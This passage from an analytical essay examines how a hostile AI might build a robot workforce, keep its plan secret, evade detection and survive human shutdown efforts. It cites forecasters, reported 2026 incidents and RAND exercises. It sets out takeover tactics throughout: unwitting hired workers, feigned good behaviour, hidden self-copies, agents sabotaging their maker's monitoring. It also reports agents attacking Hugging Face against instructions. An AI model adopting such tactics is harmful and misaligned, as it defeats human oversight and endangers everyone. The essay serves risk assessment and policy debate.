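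Large physical projects are the hardest case because they depend on trust between people in the same place. Building a factory takes someone on site who can tell that the concrete hasn't set, calm an angry subcontractor, deal with an injury and show the inspector around. Project Vend involved only a few fridges of snacks, but it still relied on people nearby to fix problems without being asked. They did so because they liked the project and trusted the company behind it.

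An AI could hire such people, as absentee owners do. It would appoint a good site manager, pay well and on time, and let the manager recruit the rest. It would have advantages over a human owner, such as being able to talk to every worker at any hour and remember everything they said. But the more it relied on the manager's judgement, the more the manager would know about the business and the harder they would be to replace. Such a manager could stop the project by resigning.

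## Replacing the hired workers with robots

If everyone died while power stations and chip factories still needed human workers, an AI would probably stop running within days or weeks, when the power grid failed and nobody was left to fix it. An AI that wants to outlast humanity must therefore replace its hired workers with robots before it kills them.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, suggested in January 2026 that forecasters should watch for "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The scenario requires slightly less, because an AI that only kept its existing machines in repair could also outlast us.

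### What has to work without people

To be self-sufficient, the machines would have to do at least these jobs:

- mine and refine quartz, copper, iron and other raw materials
- generate electricity and look after the power stations and cables
- turn quartz into silicon wafers and wafers into chips, using lithography machines, which print circuits with light
- make motors, gears, sensors and batteries for robots
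- put up buildings and carry materials between sites
- repair everything on this list, including the robots that do the repairs

No existing robots could come close to replacing the hired workers. In her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but the tractors would sit idle without people.

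Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines alone could produce anything in a sector, however slowly. This is a low standard, and a patient AI might accept a 95 per cent fall in output after killing everyone. But it would need adequacy in every job on the list at once, since robots that could do everything except make bearings would eventually wear out.

Cotra also wants somebody to work out how many people today's AIs depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions. She thinks the number matters well before it reaches zero, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people might get by with those it could coerce or win over. Such an AI could take control, but it couldn't kill everyone while it needed those people.

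### From directed workers to robots that build robots

An AI's workforce would probably grow in stages. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three: people working under an AI's direction, machines that can reproduce themselves, and manufacturing that places individual atoms. A hostile AI could stop at self-reproducing machines, and before it had them, people and robots would probably work side by side for a long time.

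At first the AI would direct hired people, who would do the physical work. They might wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could see what they were doing and tell them what to do next. This would ease one difficulty with hiring, because an AI that knew how to set up a rare machine could guide almost anybody through it, without needing one of the few people who already knew how. But output would still depend on the number of workers.

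Robots then take over the jobs they do well, and people do the rest. A robot bolted to the factory floor might do 90 per cent of a task while a person puts a box of parts beside it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee expects most workplaces to stay like this for a long time. He thinks an AI could run a whole society by instructing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all the work affordably.

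A company can't manufacture more human workers, but once robots can do all the work of making robots, each new one can help build the next. According to the economists Trammell and Korinek, self-reproducing machines would raise economic growth dramatically even if AI did no research. An AI with such robots could therefore expand quickly even if it invented nothing.

Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the people are replaceable. An AI that killed them while it still needed them would destroy itself.

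### From 10,000 robots to a billion

Suppose the AI starts with 10,000 capable robots and wants a billion, or about one for every eight people now alive. That is 100,000 times as many:

number of doublings = log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

So it needs about 17 doublings, which take about 17 years at one doubling a year, or about four years at one every three months.

| Time to double | 10,000 to 10 million robots | 10,000 to 1 billion robots |
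|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 33 years |
| 8 years | 80 years | 133 years |

A billion robots may be far more than the AI needs. Much of the world's labour goes into feeding, housing, clothing and entertaining people, and the AI could stop all of that work once they were dead. Cotra speaks of millions of robot bodies for an AI civilization of reasonable size. Reaching 10 million would take only ten doublings.

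The $10 billion from the money step wouldn't buy enough robots. At $30,000 each, it would pay for about 330,000, while a billion robots would cost $30 trillion. To get the rest, the AI would need its robots to earn money for more or build them.

How fast they could do that depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. If one robot needs a year to make another, including the parts and a share of the new mines and factories, and does nothing else, the population doubles in a year. Repairs slow this down:

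share of robot labour spent on repairs = days of robot work per repair ÷ days between breakdowns

The robots' durability may matter as much as their skill. If a robot breaks down every seven days and another robot needs one day to fix it, repairs take up about 14 per cent of the workforce's time. If fixing it takes seven days, the robots spend all their time repairing one another.

### The robots of 2026

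Few of the robots now in factories could take over from a hired worker, because most repeat programmed movements in one place and need people to bring them parts. A record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The total grew by 9 per cent, a rate that would double it in about eight years.

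Humanoid robots are a closer substitute for people, and their production is growing much faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that annual output has been doubling every six months.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts, and *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026) gives one from the market research firm IDC. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives the highest.

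| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 from China |

Counts of humanoid robots may use different definitions, for example on whether a robot on wheels qualifies. The Chinese company Unitree has built about 18,000, excluding wheeled models, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree's rival AgiBot had made 20,000 by September. These two firms alone have built nearly four times the 10,000 robots in the example, so the AI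 would need about two fewer doublings.

But the example assumed capable robots, and Denain and Rivière say most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. Customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Liao describes manufacturers putting them on trial factory lines, and the IFR says they still need to be proven reliable and efficient, according to Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

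Robots have the most trouble with unfamiliar situations. The best systems can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes, and Cotra mentions Google DeepMind videos in which robots cope with slight changes to their surroundings. That is real progress, but a flooded mine or a burnt-out transformer would be a bigger change than those.

### Bad brains or bad bodies?

A superintelligence would fix any flaws in the robots' software, so it matters a lot whether software is the problem. Cotra leans towards thinking it is. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the same view, and notes that developers have recently made impressive progress by training robot-controlling AIs at high speed in simulations.

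Machines that people control provide some good evidence for this. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. So a very clever AI could presumably do a lot with a cheap gripper.

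Lee also thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body heals and can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. An amputee with a hook has the rest of a human body to help, and the hook doesn't have to maintain itself.

A superintelligence could design better bodies, but it would have to build and test them. Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, though existing machines might need bigger knobs first. I expect durability to be the harder problem, because a clumsy robot can still finish a job slowly, while a broken one creates more work for others.

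### A part that only people can make

Exponential growth lasts only while the supply of every essential part grows too. The humanoid parts most likely to run short are reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, so robot makers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year if they got all of them.

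Suppose only people could make reducers, and they never increased production. The AI starts with 10,000 robots and doubles that number every three months. After about a year it has 180,000 robots and is adding 500,000 a year, which uses every reducer people make. From then on it adds the same number each year, however many robots it has, and would need about 2,000 years to reach a billion.

If people gradually made more reducers, the number of robots could grow only as fast as the supply of reducers. Current expansion plans would double reducer output by 2028 and again by 2030. At that pace, the number of robots would eventually double only every two years, even if robots could do all the other work in a week.

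In reality, a shortage of reducers would probably be easier to overcome. Making them doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

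80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes a cruder estimate by comparing robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If factories could turn half the total weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, almost 1,700 times as many as the current supply of reducers allows. This comparison shows that the world has enough metal and heavy industry, but car factories can't make robot joints without the right reducers.

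Denain and Rivière think building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China, if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. At $50,000 each, wages for 160,000 people would come to $8 billion a year, which is most of the AI's first $10 billion.

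These figures exclude the people who make the parts and any robots that help build robots. They are also based on ordinary human managers, so a superintelligence might well do better.

### When people do one job in twenty

Binder argues that production could grow a great deal even if a few jobs required humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then.

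This argument is a good answer to the claim that growth would never start. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, and the freed workers have to be willing and able to do the remaining job. The argument also does not support the case for extinction, because however large the economy became, an AI that killed the people doing the last 5 per cent of the work would lose all the production that depends on them.

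Lee suspects that the last 1 per cent of workers will be especially hard to replace because they are spread around the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, or do a particular job at a particular mine in Chile. The AI couldn't gather the remaining workers in one town and keep them there until it was ready.

### How fast could a whole economy copy itself?

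Robots need metal, electricity and buildings, so their growth eventually depends on all of heavy industry. Binder estimates the speed limit from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In words, the calculation for each product is:

output = amount used up in production + amount that replaces worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount built into existing equipment

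The maximum growth rate is the highest rate that meets this condition for all products at once. For example, faster growth requires more steel for new machines, but making that steel takes more machines and electricity, which also require steel.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), from the longer series behind Binder's article, applies this to 398 American industries as they operated in 2017. It replaces every worker with computers and, for physical jobs, $30,000 robots. Such a robot could pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock and did as much as a person earning $30 an hour. Allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, the paper estimates that the economy would double every nine months to 1.2 years if people reinvested all the output, and every 1.2 to 2.2 years if they consumed part of it.

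*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets the robot economy change its production methods and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling in as little as a week, a much bolder idea that the 2017 tables do not directly support.

The economy couldn't grow at full speed at first, because it now makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift towards making machines and finds that energy production, which is slow to expand, would take about four or five years to double and only about two more to double again. If plants ran day and night, there would be about 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

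By a simpler calculation in the same work, total output would double in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of American output into a self-reproducing robot sector every year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. So an AI that controlled a small part of the economy, with roughly $30 billion a year to invest, would be slower than one that controlled most of it, but by much less than a factor of 100.

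These results all assume that AI and robots can already do every job at a reasonable cost, which Lee doubts. They also rely on industry averages, so they could miss a long wait for one critical machine. A reader of Part 1 raises this concern about chips. The reply is that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that factories could make up for long delays by starting more production at once. The reader isn't convinced that extra spending can rapidly expand such a complicated industry, and neither side has modelled it in detail.

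In *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical growth to start later than growth in intelligence and to go more slowly. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make smarter AI. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, there would be a period in which an AI was already superintelligent but still needed humans to keep it running.

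Cotra and Lee disagree about when that period might end. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Both are forecasting the ordinary development of AI and robotics, while the thought experiment skips part of the wait by assuming a superintelligence at the start.

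### Nielsen's three barriers

The objections to a robot workforce are easier to compare using three barriers that Nielsen thinks even a superintelligence would face. An intellectual barrier is an idea that is hard to find, however clever the searcher is. A resource barrier is a lack of materials, energy or equipment. An experimental barrier is a fact that nobody can learn without observing the world.

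The intellectual barrier seems the lowest here, because people already know how to run mines, power stations and chip factories. The exception might be the robot body, which Lee compares to a bird. Engineers can build aeroplanes that beat birds in some respects, but are far from building one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A machine that matches a human worker might similarly require quite different technology that would take decades to develop.

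Supply chains are the main resource barrier. Globaia's *AI chain* maps about 400 places that AI hardware depends on and marks the most fragile. These include Spruce Pine in North Carolina, known for its very pure quartz, and Veldhoven in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A robot workforce would have to run such places or do without them.

The AI might not need all of these suppliers. Human companies choose their suppliers mostly to keep costs down, and an AI could choose simpler methods that no company would pay for. It could use older kinds of chip, or draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which is far slower than printing them with light but may need simpler equipment. It could also stockpile chips. These are reasonable options, but older chips do less work for the same electricity, and a stockpile would eventually run out.

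Raw materials look like less of a constraint. A billion robots of 80 kilograms would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the cars the world makes in a year. Binder puts mining at only about 1 per cent of the robot economy's output and expects oil to be the only resource that runs seriously short. Electricity would be harder to supply, because a billion robots using about one kilowatt each would need roughly a quarter of what the world now generates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. But an AI that had killed everyone could also use the power that people no longer needed.

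### What nobody has written down

I think the experimental barrier is the most serious, because much of industry depends on knowledge that exists only in workers' heads. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine.

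Nielsen's account of experiment helps to explain why intelligence alone might not be enough. He argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could work out that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolution. The quirks of an old machine are accidental in the same way. Reasoning without experiment works better where accurate theories already cover the details, which is probably why simulation works well for teaching a robot to walk but less well for finding out why a particular pump keeps leaking.

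Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that future AIs may be good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Another possible reply is that Lee's factories are empty, whereas in the scenario of hired humans the AI would take over while the workers were still there. It could watch them for years through their cameras, ask them questions, and have robots practise beside them. That would work well for anything the workers do every week.

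The AI could test whether robots can run a factory alone by sending everyone home for a month, but this would probably miss rare faults. A month-long test would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching a fault that happens once in ten years. If the AI depended on 1,000 industrial processes, and each had a 1 per cent chance every year of failing in a way that only an experienced person could fix, it would face about ten such failures a year. A superintelligence might improvise a repair, as good engineers do, but it could not ask the workers for help once they were dead.

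Slow experiments also limit how much fast thinking helps. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would still have to wait two years to show that a new bearing lasts two years, although it could test thousands of designs at once. Lee's favourite cautionary example is Starship's small wheeled delivery robot. It worked well when he saw it, and he expected such robots to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't. His best guess is that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. A hostile AI wouldn't care much about profits, but it would still have to make its robots reliable and keep them maintained.

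### Living off what people leave behind

The AI might not need to replace the whole economy before it acted. If people died and left their property intact, the AI would have billions of computers, motors and batteries, warehouses of spare parts, and solar panels, which often last 25 years or more. A modest group of robots could keep a few data centres running with salvaged equipment while the AI worked out how to make new chips.

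This makes the requirement less strict, since the AI would need only enough power, parts and robots to last until it became fully self-sufficient. For example, with ten years of spare chips, it would have ten years to build a chip factory. Cotra also says AIs might find a creative way to survive even if they had too few robots when humans died.

The plan is very risky if the AI has only a few robots. One robot might build a second from old car parts, but the second would probably be less precise, and building it would wear down the first. If each generation is worse than the last, eventually no working robots will be left. If there is only one robot, a fall down the stairs could end the plan. A thousand robots would be much safer, and a million safer still. Since killing everyone can't be undone, a careful AI would have good reason to wait until it had more robots.

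### Is nanotechnology necessary?

The nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's 2008 version would avoid nearly all of this. The tiny machines might run on sunlight and give the AI better computers. The 17 doublings might take days.

The scenario only requires machines that can keep themselves and the AI running, and ordinary robots, power stations and chip factories would do. A reader who thinks nanotechnology is impossible therefore can't reject the scenario on that ground alone. They can still reject the fast version, which depends on nanotechnology. The slower version takes years, fills large buildings, and relies throughout on people who could stop it.

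Cotra imagines an intermediate route, in which AIs in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. She thinks this might happen before ordinary robots become self-sufficient, and that nobody can confidently call it very unlikely. Lee thinks very intelligent AIs would probably find a way, but that it could take decades.

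The same test applies to the suggestion that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. The laboratory might give the AI a way to kill people, but the AI would still need something to run the power stations. An AI that wants to survive could do without robots only if the laboratory also produced machinery, living or not, that could do their work.

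### Companies may build the robots anyway

In most versions of the thought experiment, the AI builds its robot industry through front companies and unwitting workers. It may not have to, because companies are already trying to build robots that can do any job, and customers would be glad to have them. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that AI companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. The longer it takes for AI to become superintelligent, the more robots will already exist for it to use.

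Binder expects that it will be hard to prevent the build-out once AI can do human work. A state or country that banned the robots would see its neighbours get rich, and even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to stop everyone else too. Cotra doubts that regulations, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready.

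If this is right, the AI can skip much of the hiring step and most of its costs. It could behave well, help companies automate, and wait. The doublings would happen in full view, and other people would pay for them. At the end, the AI would need to gain control of the robots through its makers' trust, by hacking, or by persuading whoever was in charge.

But companies seeking profit may not automate jobs completely. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a person who carries boxes and clears jams costs less than a robot that can do both. Cotra replies that the easiest way to automate the last jobs will be with general-purpose robots, which would learn many kinds of work together, much as language models learned to write essays and programs from the same broad training.

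Lee's argument is about cost, so it gets weaker as robots get cheaper. But if he is right about even a few trades, businesses throughout the economy would sensibly keep human workers wherever they were cheaper than machines. A hostile AI would have to replace those workers itself, by ordering robots that made no commercial sense for jobs that people were already doing well.

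## Whether people or rival AI systems would stop it

An AI's plan to hire people and build robots would probably take years. In that time, people could discover the plan and stop it, or another AI could block it.

### The arithmetic of a secret

In a simple model of secrecy, N people know the secret, and each has the same chance p of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that somebody reveals it within t years is:

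chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person keeps quiet for one year, and the AI needs that to happen N × t times, once for each person in each year. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking each year (p = 0.001) and the AI needs five years. The chance of exposure is then about 5 per cent if ten people know and over 99 per cent if 1,000 know.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed, and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. For each secret, he took the largest number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that it had at least an even chance of coming out by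 then. The resulting leak rates were about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year, all lower than the 1 in 1,000 above. The table shows the simple model's results at these rates for a secret that has to last five years. Grimes's own formula gives slightly lower figures for large groups.

| People who know | 4 in a million | 245 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |
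| 100 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 71% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent risk of exposure. But Grimes chose figures that favoured the conspirators, to show that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would still be exposed in under four years. For the surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff. If only 300 knew, the leak rate would be about 100 times higher.

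There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Grimes acknowledges this and thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but the true rate for any particular secret could still be almost anywhere in the table. A secret kept by 1,000 people could therefore be nearly safe or nearly certain to come out.

The number of people who know would probably also grow with the project. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed his equations for cases like this, without affecting his conclusions. The simple model can cover growth by adding up the number of people who know in each year. If 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 people know in successive years, and p is 0.001, the chance of exposure is about 36 per cent after four years and 76 per cent after five. Most of the risk comes in the final year, when the AI may be close to no longer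 needing secrecy.

### Workers who have nothing to reveal

N counts only the people who know the secret. The AI could employ 100,000 people without telling anyone that it plans to kill everybody, in which case N would be zero and the formula would give no chance of a leak. It would have good reason to keep quiet, because anyone who learned of the plan would be one of the intended victims and would want to stop it much more than a typical government employee wants to expose a surveillance programme.

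A few people might have to know something less alarming, such as that the company's real owner is an AI. If a dozen people knew that for five years, the chance of a leak would be about 6 per cent at the 1-in-1,000 rate. Even a leak might not do much damage. A story about a robotics firm that takes orders from an AI would embarrass the firm, but many readers would think it was a publicity stunt.

Grimes models only leaks by the people involved, and says that discovery by outsiders would make exposure more likely. Outsiders are probably the bigger danger to a hostile AI. A robot factory needs planning permission, a large electricity supply and constant deliveries, and anyone can photograph it from the road. Suppose a bank, a tax office, an insurer, a safety inspector and a newspaper each have a 5 per cent chance every year of finding out who controls the company. Even if no worker knows anything,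 the chance that at least one of the five finds out within five years is about 72 per cent.

An inspector who visited the factory would see it making robots, as the company says it does. Only the AI and its copies would know about the plan to kill people. There might be indirect clues, such as a company that keeps buying robots for jobs that people do more cheaply. An investor might notice that, but would be more likely to blame bad management than to suspect a plot.

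### How quickly people noticed in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how well people can detect AIs that are working together against instructions, though it is a weak test of secrecy because the agents made little effort to hide. Even so, OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into another company, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

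The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It admitted this publicly the next day. OpenAI has since said that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

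So the victim noticed before the agents' maker did, and a public explanation came 13 days after the main attack began. That is slow if an AI needs only a week, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 version, but very fast compared with the years the hired-humans plan would take. The attack also harmed a company that had good reason to investigate, which an AI running a legal business could avoid doing. Detection may get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in December that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

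### Would people act on a warning?

The simple model is too optimistic in assuming that a secret ends once one person talks, as two of Grimes's cases show. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic tests, and they ignored him for years. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it didn't become a public scandal until 1972. An employee who warned that a robotics company was going to kill everyone would have even more trouble being believed.

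The ten-step plan's author thinks the AI wouldn't need secrecy, because people wouldn't shut it down even if they knew about it. The AI would have arranged for many companies to make money from it, and it would also try to influence the debate. Even if nearly everyone agreed to act, they would have to turn off the internet or find every computer running a copy of the AI, and the author expects them to fail.

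The argument that the AI would survive makes one claim about politics and another about engineering, either of which would be enough if true. The author is highly confident of both. The political claim rests mostly on a low opinion of how people handle emergencies, illustrated by *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people argue about an approaching comet until it hits them. The film is weak support for the claim, because people do sometimes act quickly against a common danger.

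In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky makes the more modest argument that the scale of the threat "could easily remain ambiguous" even after people had seen AIs misbehave. He expects scattered incidents of AIs being caught stealing or lying, but doesn't expect the world to stop using AI because of them. There might also be little time to act on these warnings, because a revolt can turn into open fighting very quickly once the rebels think they can win.

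The events after the Hugging Face attack fit this expectation. OpenAI investigated, invited outsiders to investigate too, and tightened its monitoring. It then released more capable models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot" and is not sure that people will get another one as clear, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down the problem.

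Karnofsky's argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or corrupt. Nearly everything the AI does before the last step of the hired-humans plan could be legal and useful. A government that closed every company with obscure owners and many robots would mostly close harmless ones, and their workers and customers would object.

### Visible harm

People react much more strongly once somebody has died. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran to see how the US government might respond to an AI crisis. The 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest mostly analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew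 who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In all four exercises the players wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected and disconnect essential services. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. They were willing to act, but had trouble choosing a response while they didn't know who was responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to stop the AI spreading. They could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time.

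The players also doubted they could do what they wanted. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. But they found some measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting power and water systems.

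The games lasted two hours, and the players didn't face the consequences of their decisions. The games also began with a disaster, which the AI in the hired-humans scenario has strong reason to avoid. It could avoid hurting anyone until its robots could operate without people. A patient AI might therefore never provoke the strong response that a clumsy or impatient one would face after causing visible harm.

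### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued Anthropic an order restricting its most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were widely used and had caused no known disaster. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees.

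The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It did this even though it objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards is no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

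The evidence of danger was slight compared with 26 deaths in Los Angeles. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that, according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic said other models on the market could find the same weaknesses. Axios, as relayed by 9to5Mac, reported that officials had earlier tried and failed to stop the model's release.

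This is good evidence against the claim that people would never act without proof of harm. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says the Commerce Department probably used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly. It could therefore take two of the world's most capable models out of use in an evening, without the government having to win a public debate or negotiate a treaty.

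Less than three weeks after the shutdown, DW reported that the department had lifted the controls and that Fable 5 would be back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on rules for these models and future ones. Thomas and colleagues found in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the department had kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. This was a reasonable way to settle a dispute with a law-abiding company, but a hostile AI would presumably promise to behave, whether or not it meant to, if that would restore its freedom.

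The withdrawal also caused relatively little disruption, because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working. Shutting down every advanced AI would be far more disruptive and would need the agreement of other countries. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out one company, which led some people to suspect a political motive. Similar suspicion would also hinder a future government that ordered a shutdown for a much better reason.

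### Copies without an owner

Anthropic could obey the order because it controlled access to the models. Customers used them over the internet and never had copies, so the company could stop answering their requests. The government had to find only one organisation, which had a known address and lawyers, and had a great deal to lose by refusing.

If a hostile AI had copied itself onto other people's computers, nobody could switch off all the copies at once, and no court could threaten its owner with a fine. Each copy would be on a machine belonging to somebody who might not know it was there, possibly in a country whose government didn't want to help. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. They would miss about ten on average, and any copy they missed could start copying itself again. The chance of finding all 1,000 would be about 0.004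 per cent.

This calculation is too favourable to the AI if only a limited number of computers can run it. The most capable models need large amounts of specialised hardware, most of which is in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Karnofsky accepts that people who knew about the threat could attack or shut down the few areas where most servers are. A government that kept track of advanced chips would know where to start looking. But if the AI could rent space in ordinary data centres under false names, their owners would have to tell its work apart from other customers' work.

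The AI might also hide inside the company that made it. Cotra worries about a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running on its maker's computers and weakens the systems meant to detect it. The company could shut the group down but wouldn't know it had a reason to. It would go on supplying computing power and building better models, which the group could also try to win over. In August 2026 Cotra thought the leading agents would probably be capable of starting such a hidden operation within six months. OpenAI reports that its models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure during the July incident, which is some evidence that the first stage of this route is possible.

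If people couldn't find all the copies, they might consider more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI designed to fight the rogue one. Vox points out that stopping such an AI might mean destroying the internet or large parts of it. That would also cut off hospitals, banks and food suppliers, so governments would need to be very sure of the threat first. They might never be sure if the threat stayed as ambiguous as Karnofsky expects.

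Robot factories are an easier target for the authorities than copies of the AI, because software can move to another country in minutes and a factory can't. Soldiers could occupy the building, the electricity company could cut off its power, and a court could freeze the owner's bank account. An AI that lost its factories might survive as software, but it would still depend on human workers and so couldn't safely kill everyone. People could therefore prevent extinction by this route by keeping the AI from building a robot workforce, even if they couldn't delete every copy. They might have to keep doing so for as long as any copy existed.

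### Why rivals matter so much

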